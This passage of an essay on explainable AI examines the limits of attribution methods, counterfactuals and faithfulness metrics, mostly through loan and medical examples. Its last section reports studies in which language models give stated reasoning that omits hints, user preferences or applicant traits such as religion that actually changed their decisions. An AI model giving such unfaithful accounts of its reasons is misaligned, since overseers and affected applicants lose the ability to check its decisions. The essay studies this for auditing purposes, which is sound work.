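The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that anchors do not overlap, so collecting more does not help. The standard is severe, since an explanation counts as informative only if it excludes something with certainty. A record of a thousand earlier outputs would also fail, because a flexible enough model could match all of them and still give the next applicant any output. The theorems are about the general difficulty of learning an unknown function without assumptions about it. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models improbable without excluding them, and they accept that uninformative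 explanations can still be useful for debugging.

### Contrived models and trained ones

Both sets of proofs use models adjusted to mislead people who read the explanations, and a defender of SHAP can reply that training seldom produces such models. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence against that reply.

The first result concerns an average over simple models rather than the least favourable model. The models have the form *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn from a bell curve. For a suitable baseline, the attribution at *x* = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. For example, with *a* = 1 and *n* = 2, the model is *x*² − *x*, whose output is 0 and rising at *x* = 1. If half the baseline cases are at −0.8 and half at 0.8, the average baseline output is 0.64. Subtracting this from the output at *x* = 1 gives an attribution of −0.64. The minus sign could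 mislead a reader into thinking that a higher *x* would lower the output.

Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three were collections of small images. For 20 test cases per network, the researchers moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. This showed whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results about as well as guessing. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case, did much better on some of the tables but no better than chance on the images.

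The image results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the study treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people read heat maps by region. The tabular data is a fairer test, and SHAP's poor performance on it suggests that the theorem matters in practice. However, the networks were small, and the study did not include the tree-based models that many organisations use for tabular data.

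Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the local methods did better on tabular data because networks trained on it can be quite simple. If so, this fits Günther's results, in which explanations become informative as models become simpler. The defender of SHAP is therefore partly right, since a trained model may well be simple enough for its explanations to support the conclusions people draw from them. But the recipient has to know that the model is simple, and an applicant who receives only a list of attributions cannot tell whether it is smooth or jagged.

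Suppose the lender also tells her that an altered application would score 0.50, and guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.10 for each unit of distance between applications. The threshold is 0.70, so every application within two units of the altered one would also get the loan. Günther and colleagues prove that, with a limit of this kind, a counterfactual is informative even if it may not be the closest one, as long as the lender reports the counterfactual's score. The attribution methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested exactly recover a linear model's behaviour near the case.

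A lender can find out whether an income £1,000 higher would change a decision by running one altered application through the model. Broader questions take more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether a 5 percent change in ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, could move an output by more than 1 percent. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 random queries would detect such sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works best for narrow questions.

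### Suppressor variables

Even complete knowledge of the model may not show whether a feature is a relevant criterion. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure normally varies with age, a model can predict the disease better if it takes the patient's age into account.

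In a simplified version, let *z* be the part of the blood pressure reading that reflects the disease, and let *n* be the part that reflects age. Both are measured from the average patient, and *z* is what the model has to predict. The model sees two features:

*x₁* = *z* + *n* (blood pressure)

*x₂* = *n* (age)

The best possible model is *x₁* − *x₂*, which equals *z* exactly. For a patient with *z* = 1 and *n* = 2, the features are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. With the average patient as the baseline, SHAP multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between the patient's value and the average, so blood pressure gets 3 and age gets −2. A doctor might conclude that the patient's age is evidence against the disease, although people of every age are equally likely to have it. Statisticians call a feature like *x₂* a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relationship with the target,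 but it improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how a range of methods behave in a two-feature problem of this kind. Gradients, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give the suppressor a non-zero value. Counterfactual explanations also change the suppressor. If the model flags anyone with a positive output, the closest unflagged case to our patient has both features at 2.5. According to this counterfactual, the model would not have flagged her if her blood pressure had been slightly lower and she had been slightly older, though being older would do nothing about the disease.

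Whether the −2 is a mistake depends on what it is meant to describe. It is correct as a description of the model, because if blood pressure stays at 3 and the age feature changes from 2 to 0, the output rises from 1 to 3. In terms of the four claims, this output did depend on age. Across the whole population, however, the model's output is not correlated with age, because the subtraction removes the correlation. Haufe and colleagues argue that this makes it unclear what people mean when they say a model "bases its decision" on a feature. They propose requiring that a method mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. Unless a method meets this requirement, they argue, a doctor cannot use its attributions to check a model against medical knowledge.

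Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right attribution depends on its purpose. They compare two ways of filling in missing features for SHAP, interventional (ignoring the known features) and conditional (using only values that fit them). They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data to predict default, then, one at a time, reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the feature that had the highest attribution. Resetting features in the interventional order reduced the predicted risk much faster. In a second experiment, they used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 because it shared credit among correlated genes.

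The dispute predates Sarpong and Commey's paper. They recount that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every use, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because the interventional one tests the model on combinations of feature values that never occur.

Both versions still give suppressors nonzero attributions. If *z* and *n* are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, conditional SHAP gives our patient 1.25 for blood pressure and −0.25 for age. Conditional attributions can also credit a feature that isn't an input to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths using age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and body mass index still received credit because it correlates with those inputs.

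It seems best to treat the attribution of −2 as a true statement about the model that people easily misread as a statement about the disease. But Haufe's requirement goes too far if it becomes a test of relevance. A doctor who sees a blood pressure reading of 3 has good reason to ask the patient's age, since that reading points to *z* = 3 in a patient of average age but *z* = 1 in this one. Age is relevant here, although only as a correction to the reading. The requirement also has trouble with interactions. Suppose half the population carries each of two genes, independently of the other, and a disease affects exactly those people who carry only one. Neither gene alone is associated with the disease, but nobody could predict it without knowing about both.

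### Benchmarks for suppressors

Because suppressors are easy to build into artificial data, researchers use them to test attribution methods. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated 100 datasets of 8×8-pixel images. The signal that separated the two classes was on the left side of each image. A distracting pattern overlapped this signal in the upper left corner and also appeared in the upper right, where a model could use it to subtract the distraction. Linear classifiers reached almost perfect accuracy on the clearest images.

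The researchers scored each method on how well it ranked the pixels associated with the class above the others, with 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. LIME stayed at around 0.6 even on the clearest images, as did methods that shuffle a feature's values and measure the loss of accuracy. SHAP did moderately well. The best methods use correlations in the training data. One of them, Pattern, measures how each feature varies together with the model's output. In the blood pressure example, Pattern gives age a score of exactly 0, because the output *z* does not vary with *n*.

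*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends Pattern, which was designed for linear models, to more complex ones. The new method, PatternLocal, starts with a local explanation such as LIME's, then uses training cases similar to the one being explained to work out which features vary with the explanation's output. On artificial images containing geometric shapes, it assigned less importance to irrelevant pixels than the established methods did. It needs representative training data with enough similar cases, which an outsider examining a lender's model will rarely have.

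These benchmarks score a method on whether it finds features associated with the class. The classifiers also used the distracting pixels, so a low score does not show that the method misdescribed the model. The same caution applies to a test in *Feature salience* by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026). They trained image networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs: one with a watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, one with it on half of each, and one without it. In the first version, the watermark is a shortcut. In the second, it is unrelated to the animal, but a network may need to correct for it to detect the features underneath, which makes it a possible suppressor.

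The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark, and their performance dropped sharply when it became equally common on both animals. Yet five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all the networks, including those that had never seen it in training. Whether the test image had a watermark accounted for more than 45 percent of the variation in how strongly the methods highlighted that area, but whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for at most 3 percent. The heat maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detecting filter. The highlighting may be partly accurate, since adding watermarks to the test images also slightly reduced the performance of the networks trained without them. But because the watermark is highlighted in all three situations, a developer can't tell from a heat map whether her network has learned the shortcut,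 the only one of the three problems that needs fixing.

### What the model alone cannot show

The problem goes beyond any particular method. Suppose a lender also uses the model *x₁* − *x₂*, where *x₁* is an applicant's income and *x₂* is her debt payments, both measured from the average, and the two are unrelated across applicants. If repayment depends on the income left after debt payments, the debt payments are direct evidence about repayment. An applicant with values of 3 and 2 gets attributions of 3 and −2, the same as the patient. The model, the case and the baseline are numerically identical, so any method that uses only these must give the same result for both. The two examples differ in how the features relate to each other and to the target in the world.

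This also limits the case for readable models. Someone can read the whole formula *x₁* − *x₂* and still not know whether *x₂* is evidence or a correction. Haufe and colleagues make this point against the view that simple models are self-explanatory. They add that common faithfulness tests, which delete a feature and check whether predictions get worse, will also rate a suppressor as important. That result is correct about the model, but it doesn't show how the suppressor relates to the disease.

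*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The core argument was checked in the proof assistant Lean. If a lender records both monthly and annual income, one trained model may rely mainly on monthly income and a retrained version on annual income. A ranking that is faithful to each model must reverse the order, so it is not stable, and a ranking that stays the same must misdescribe one of them. This conflict can be avoided only by leaving the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

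Interpreting an attribution as evidence about the world therefore requires knowing how the features got their values. Training data can show that age and blood pressure are correlated, but we need medical knowledge to say that age affects blood pressure and not the reverse. An auditor also needs background knowledge when a hiring model gives weight to applicants' sex. The model may be favouring one sex or removing a difference between the sexes from some other measure, and the attribution does not show which.

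## Tests on models whose workings are known

Developers rarely have an independent record of what their model relies on, so they cannot check whether an explanation is correct. Researchers therefore build models whose workings they know in advance. They might paste a label onto every training image of one class, confirm that the network depends on it, and then see whether explanations reveal this. They also need a second network that ignores the label, because a method that highlights the label for both networks cannot show which one uses it. Most of these tests score explanations on whether they find what the model uses, whereas the suppressor benchmarks scored them on finding features associated with the target.

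### Randomised networks

In an early test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a heat map that describes the trained network should change a great deal. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed when the layers nearest the output were randomised. They still traced the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge detector does. Such maps may have seemed convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the label "bird".

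The 2018 tests also retrained networks on shuffled labels. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, made a similar comparison for SHAP, using a table of breast cancer data. One classifier learned from the real diagnoses and reached 96 percent accuracy, while another of the same type learned from random labels. In their examples, the SHAP charts for the two are hard to tell apart. Both charts may be accurate, since SHAP works from the model's outputs, but a doctor looking at one couldn't tell whether it described a useful model or a worthless one.

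Passing a randomisation test shows that a method's explanations depend on the model, but they may still point to the wrong features.

### Planted shortcuts

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images. The researchers wanted to find out whether explanations would lead her to the tag.

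The researchers planted three shortcuts in the images: a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The images were knee X-rays, photographs of dog breeds, and hand X-rays, which the networks sorted into five bone-age groups. Each shortcut marked a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty. To check that a network relied on a shortcut, the researchers added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the marked class. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if its answer switched more than 85 percent of the time. It counted as clean if its answer switched less than 10 percent of the time for every shortcut and class.

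The study tested three types of explanation. Four gradient methods produced heat maps. A concept activation method called TCAV measured how strongly a prediction depended on a user-defined concept, such as "tag". Training-point ranking ordered the training images by their influence on a prediction.

For heat maps, the researchers used a similarity index on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The ideal map for a network that relies on the tag highlights the tag and nothing else. These are the results for hand X-rays:

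| Comparison | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network relying on the tag, tagged images: similarity to the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network, tagged images: similarity to the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged images: similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

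The first row is encouraging because the maps pick out a tag that the network relies on. The second row gives the false alarms, and the scores are not much lower. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map better for the clean network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). Clark and colleagues' watermark test had the same problem in 2026. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test, detected the tag best but also gave the most false alarms, as expected of a method that highlights edges whatever the network has learned.

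All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew where to look. A blur has no sharp outline to highlight. Even if a map did highlight the background, the engineer would still have to work out that the background's sharpness mattered rather than its contents.

The third row represents an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. Their numbers are less clear, because three of the four methods produced maps for the two networks that were only weakly similar by their own standard. The index does not measure whether anyone would recognise the difference as a sign of trouble.

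TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It detected reliance on the blur poorly, even when they tested for blur. When they tested only concepts unrelated to the shortcuts, its scores did not distinguish the defective networks from clean ones. For all three shortcuts, training-point ranking put more of the marked images near the top when the network relied on the shortcut. But only someone who already suspected the shortcut would choose a marked test image and count the marked training images.

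The study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions. In the group without a warning, it fell to 3 with any of the three explanations, so the explanations made people more doubtful but not enough to reject the classifier. People who saw ranked training images also gave the clean classifier a 3, so some of this doubt was not a response to the shortcut. In the group with a warning, only TCAV lowered the median for the classifier with a shortcut to 2.

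### Information that people miss

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of this conclusion. They first criticise the similarity index. For a toy task with simple shapes, they invented a perfect heat map method and one that produced pure noise. The perfect method scored 1.000 for similarity to the ideal map and the noise scored 0.965, so on images like these the index can make a useless method look nearly perfect.

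Their alternative is to train a classifier to do the engineer's job:

1. Train 100 networks that rely on a shortcut and 100 that do not.
2. Produce explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind each explanation came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would give 50 percent. The images came from two sets of computer-generated shapes, and the shortcut was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. With heat maps from integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72 to 83 percent of the time on one set and at least 98 percent on the other. It scored 68 to 89 percent with ranked training images and 57 to 74 percent with concepts.

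The classifier succeeded even with heat maps of images that contained no shortcut and belonged to classes the shortcut had never marked. On the second set of shapes, it was right at least 98 percent of the time with these heat maps, although Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of a problem in them. They conclude that people fail to extract a good deal of the information about shortcuts that explanations contain. They did not test people, but the hesitant ratings in the 2022 experiment fit this view.

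It is less clear what the information consists of. Images of this kind contained no shortcut for the invented perfect heat maps to highlight, so the classifier's accuracy with those maps was 49 percent. The real maps must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps because learning a shortcut changes how a network processes everything else. An engineer could use such a difference to detect that something is wrong with her network, but not to identify the problem.

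She would also have trouble building the classifier. The researchers trained a separate one for each shortcut, and each needs 70 example networks that rely on that shortcut. Anyone who can produce those networks already knows which shortcut to look for. The reply shows that the information exists, but Adebayo and colleagues' practical conclusion still holds for an engineer who has one network and doesn't already suspect a shortcut.

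### Different models, different explanations

Suppose a rival lender's model starts at 0.40, adds 0.28 for a low income and adds 0.22 for a recent default. It scores our four applications at 0.40, 0.68, 0.62 and 0.90, so with the same threshold it accepts and refuses the same people as the original model. It also gives our applicant the same score. SHAP attributes 0.20 to her income and 0.30 to her default for the original model, and 0.28 to her income and 0.22 to her default for the rival's. Both lists are correct, but the main reason for the refusal is her default in the first and her income in the second.

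*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models that make the same prediction rank the features differently. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. For the cases where all five models predicted the same class (68 percent on average), it compared each pair of models' SHAP rankings of the features. In 35.4 percent of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

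The disagreements extended to the most important features. In 77 percent of comparisons, the two models did not have the same top three. On census data about income, the top features for XGBoost, a tree model, were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation, while those for the logistic regression were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would have found a lead only in the logistic regression's explanations.

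Two models that predict the same class for one person can still give that person different scores and treat other people differently, so much of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the models. Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model is the main cause, relying mainly on an experiment in which XGBoost, retrained with a different random seed, gave exactly the same rankings, while the correlation between its rankings and those for logistic regression was only 0.37. The identical rankings are weaker evidence than they seem, because XGBoost makes no random choices under its usual default settings and the retrained copy may have been the same model. In a more informative comparison, rankings correlated below 0.5 for 10 percent of pairs of tree models, 34 percent of pairs of neural networks, and 40 to 49 percent of pairs of models of different types. The type of model seems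 to matter, but retraining a neural network causes almost as much disagreement as switching to another type.

Counterfactuals have the same problem. Using a tree model and German credit data, Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant. Fewer than half of them also changed the decision of a logistic regression. An applicant who follows such advice could be refused again if the lender has since changed its model, even if both models would have refused her original application.

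### Measures of faithfulness

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the model's grounds in advance, so developers use numerical measures of faithfulness instead. Most of these alter the input and compare the change in output with what the explanation implies. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss three:

- Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the features named in the explanation remain. A smaller drop is better.
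- Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when those features are removed and the rest remain. A larger drop is better.
- Infidelity is the average of [ *φ* · *I* − ( *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*) ) ]², where *φ* is the list of attributions, *I* is an alteration to the input and *s* is the score. It measures how badly the attributions predict the effect of each alteration, so lower is better.

Any two of these measures can provably rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A variation on the loan example shows how. Suppose the score starts at 0.40 and a low income adds 0.10. A recent default or a court judgment for debt adds 0.40, but having both adds no more than having one. An applicant with all three problems scores 0.90. One explanation of her refusal names the default, and another names her income.

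| Explanation | Score with only this problem | Sufficiency | Score without this problem | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent default | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Low income | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The first explanation scores better on sufficiency, and the second scores better on comprehensiveness. The default alone would be enough to get her refused, but removing it would make no difference because the court judgment would still get her refused. Infidelity scores depend on which alterations the analyst tries. If the analyst removes one problem at a time, a list that credits 0.10 to income and nothing to the default or the judgment gets a perfect score, while SHAP, which credits 0.20 each to the default and the judgment, gets a worse one.

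The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are. Shanklin and colleagues reasonably conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to make a definite claim before anyone can check it, and its purpose should determine what it claims.

They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice. The procedure lists the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk (measured in log-odds, a rescaled probability), but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting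 either credit history or credit use would lower her risk by 4 points, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the lender's record of her credit use is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case, but it would fail in the example of the default and the court judgment, where it would assign no effect to either.

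A measure can also give higher scores to methods that work in a similar way. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on 32 datasets. Feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time and records the change in output, averaged between 0.79 and 0.99 on a faithfulness measure with a maximum of 1. SHAP averaged between 0.21 and 0.57. The researchers suspect that ablation scored so well because the measure also works by altering features. Their settings may also have lowered SHAP's scores, since they allowed only 200 samples per explanation for datasets with more than 90 features on average.

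Pereira and colleagues also compared cases that every model classified correctly with cases that every model got wrong. On one faithfulness measure, explanations for the two groups scored almost the same. On the other, for the most accurate models, LIME's explanations scored better for wrong answers (0.50) than for right ones (0.25). The exact figures mean little because the test used only five cases per class from each dataset, but they do not support the idea that a faithful explanation indicates a correct decision.

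### Predicting the model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a more direct test. If an explanation method describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to reconstruct the model's predictions from the explanations alone. For SHAP, the procedure is:

1. Calculate attributions for many training cases.
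2. For each feature, group the cases by the feature's value and average the attributions in each group. This gives a curve showing the feature's effect at each value.
3. For a new case, read the effect of each feature from its curve, and add the effects to a constant.
4. Compare the total with the model's actual output.

The score is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the reconstruction reproduces. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, SHAP scored 0.80 and LIME 0.54. Rescaling each curve raised LIME's score to 0.76 but SHAP's only to 0.82, so most of LIME's problem was that its effects were the wrong size. Shuffling the values along each curve lowered SHAP's score to −0.42, which confirms that the score depends on the content of the explanations.

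They then deliberately damaged explanations and checked how often different measures ranked the intact version higher. Their own measure did so 97 percent of the time, and an established measure called faithfulness correlation did so 98 percent of the time. Infidelity did fairly well when the damage was added noise, but it ranked the shuffled curves above the intact ones about two thirds of the time. Two measures of simplicity, which give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, usually ranked the damaged versions higher. A developer who chose explanations for their simplicity could therefore end up with worse ones.

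The proposed test measures how well a method describes the model in general, but it cannot check the explanation of one refused loan. For a single case, an invented list of values with the same total as the SHAP values would reconstruct the score just as well, so many cases are needed to tell the two apart. The test also adds up separate effects, so a method does not score higher for describing interactions, such as the extra 0.20 in the original loan model.

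### Explanations from an interested party

A developer debugging her own model wants the most revealing explanation, while a lender that expects a complaint has a reason to prefer one that is hard to contest. Bordt and colleagues call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial. They argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for adversarial situations because the lender has so many defensible explanations to choose from.

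The lender can choose the method, for example. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to the same model and person, and got markedly different charts. The lender can also choose among counterfactuals, of which Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each individual in the German credit data. It can choose the reference data as well. A lender that used SHAP to compare a woman only with other women would report an attribution of 0 for sex.

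A lender can also influence explanations by changing the model itself. Many explanation methods run the model on unrealistic inputs, and a lender could change how the model treats those inputs without affecting any real applicant. Bordt and colleagues cite researchers who have manipulated explanations in this way. An inspector who reads the code might catch deliberate tampering, but would find it hard to object if the lender had picked whichever of two equally accurate models gave the more convenient explanations. None of this is evidence that lenders actually do these things.

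Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly, for instance by comparing its decisions for different groups on data she chooses. This is good advice for a regulator, but it is little help to an applicant, who usually cannot run the model and has only the explanation she was given.

They also claim that a complicated model has no unique, true reason for its decision. That is right in general, but a specific comparison still has a definite result. If our original applicant had an ordinary income and everything else on her form stayed the same, the model would score her at 0.60, whoever did the calculation. Most of the lender's freedom comes from choosing which comparison to report. A rule that fixed the comparison in advance, or let the applicant choose it, would remove much of that freedom, though the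 lender would still choose the model.

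## Tests of the reasons language models give

A lender that uses a large language model (LLM) to assess applications can get reasons without a separate explanation method, because the model can write them in the same reply as its decision. An LLM is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, with each new piece depending on all the text so far. Given our applicant's file, it might write that the lender should refuse her because of her low income and recent default. The refusal may have depended on something else, even though both facts are in the file and are respectable reasons.

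### Reasons written before and after the decision

If the model writes "refuse" before its reasons, the reasons cannot affect the decision. The model then produces words that plausibly follow a loan file and a refusal, and in the human writing it learned from, refusals usually come with acceptable reasons. Even if the code number on the old application form had tipped the decision, the rationale would probably still cite the applicant's income, because refusal letters cite income.

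A model can also write out its reasoning before it decides. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to produce a long one before every answer. The written reasoning becomes part of the input to the decision, so it can affect the decision. But the file is still part of the input too, so the form code can influence the decision directly, as well as influencing which facts the reasoning emphasises. The reasoning does not have to mention the code in either case.

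A reason can also be accurate about the applicant without having produced the decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of LLM hiring systems, checks whether a model's stated reasons agree with the résumé, and acknowledges that this does not show whether the reasons reflect the model's computation. Employers still need this check, because a reason that misreports the résumé is useless. Whether a sound rationale written afterwards could justify a rejection is a philosophical question.

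### The cue test

Researchers cannot look up the true reason for an LLM's answer, so they plant one:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that should make no difference, such as a remark that a professor favours option A.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switched to the one the cue suggests.
4. Count how many of the stated reasons in those cases mention the cue.

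If 200 of 1,000 answers switch when the cue is added, and the stated reasons mention the cue for 50 of those 200, the rate is 25 percent. Some switches happen by chance, because an LLM can answer the same question differently on different runs. If 40 of the 200 would have switched without the cue, and the stated reasons for those 40 never mention it, the rate among the remaining 160 is 31 percent.

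Turpin and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One cue rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right option was always (A). On 13 reasoning tasks, such cues reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percent, and the written explanations systematically failed to mention them. Anthropic, which develops Claude, repeated the test on reasoning models in 2025. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so 39 percent of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

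Results for newer models vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran 12 reasoning models 41,832 times and found that the rate at which they mentioned a hint that had influenced their answer ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Part of the variation between studies comes from what researchers count as a mention. Young (2026) applied three detection methods to 10,276 pieces of reasoning in which a hint had influenced the answer. Because the methods gave different results, Young argues that faithfulness, measured this way, is not an objective property of a model. Rates are therefore hard to compare between studies, although comparisons within a study are safer.

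In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions on matters of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with cues about which answer the user would prefer. The cues were either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, such as emails or browsing history, as can happen when an LLM is connected to files and databases. Some cues stated the preference outright, and others left the model to infer it. Among the answers that matched the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it.

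For all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this less often when the preference came through a tool, and also when it was implicit. The gap between the two channels ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, though the text of the cue was identical. A second judge model found higher rates for every model but confirmed the main pattern. A lending system that retrieves an applicant's emails or bank records would receive most of its information through tools, where such omissions were more common.

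### Decisions about people

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about lending. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions. A language model, rather than the researchers, chose which facts to test by reading 30 applications for each task and proposing facts that might affect the decision. For each fact, the researchers generated two versions of every application, one with the fact and one without it or with its opposite. If the fact makes no difference, any changes in the decision between versions are due to chance and should go in each direction about equally often, so a clear imbalance shows that the fact matters. With the help of another model, the researchers then read the cases where the decision changed, and counted a fact as unmentioned if the tested model cited it as a justification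 in at most 30 percent of them.

On the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the file said they belonged to a minority religion. Over 2,500 applications, that is a net difference of about 92 approvals. Religion was cited in the reasoning in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the stated reason for the refusal was that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem, while the stated reason for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

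Across the three tasks, the unmentioned effects were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. Those for gender all favoured women, and those for race all favoured minority applicants. The pipeline also found effects nobody had been looking for, including one for formal writing in loan applications. To test the pipeline, the researchers instructed a model to apply particular biases without mentioning them in its reasoning, and the pipeline detected 85 percent of these biases. The pipeline cannot find an influence that no person or model has proposed. Rewriting an application may also change more than the intended fact, and the researchers discarded 42 percent of the proposed facts for that reason.

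This is strong evidence that religion affects a model's decisions in general, but weaker evidence about any one applicant. Each version of an application went through the model only once, so a different decision for the two versions could be due to chance. To find out whether one refusal depended on religion, an auditor would have to run both versions of that application many times.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) reports a similar result for a single medical exam question about a patient. The patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, about three times that of the next factor, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it.

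Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested newer models on a task from their employer, the bank BNY. Each model received one of 100 invented client profiles with 18 features, recommended one of 13 financial advisors, and named the three features that had influenced the choice most. The researchers then measured each feature's influence in two ways:

- Necessity: change only this feature, usually to its opposite, and record how often the recommendation changes.
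- Sufficiency: hide the other 17 features and record how often the recommendation stays the same.

The prompt disclosed the standard by telling the models to consider both questions. Even so, the order in which they listed their three features correlated only weakly with measured influence, at about 0.35 on either measure, where 1 is perfect agreement. In about 58 percent of replies, at least one feature the model did not name scored higher than the weakest one it named.

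That last figure overstates the problem. Each reply left 15 features unnamed, and the researchers scored each feature on only three trials, so some unnamed feature will fairly often outscore the weakest named one by chance. The features that the models named often, such as age and financial goals, also had the most influence across all clients, with a correlation of 0.90 for necessity. An operator who read many of these explanations could learn roughly what the system responds to, but a single client's explanation is a much less reliable guide to her own recommendation.

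Longer reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which features to name, but did not steadily improve the order it put them in. An unnamed feature scored higher on sufficiency than a named one in 76 percent of replies when the model answered without reasoning, and in 40 percent at the highest reasoning setting.

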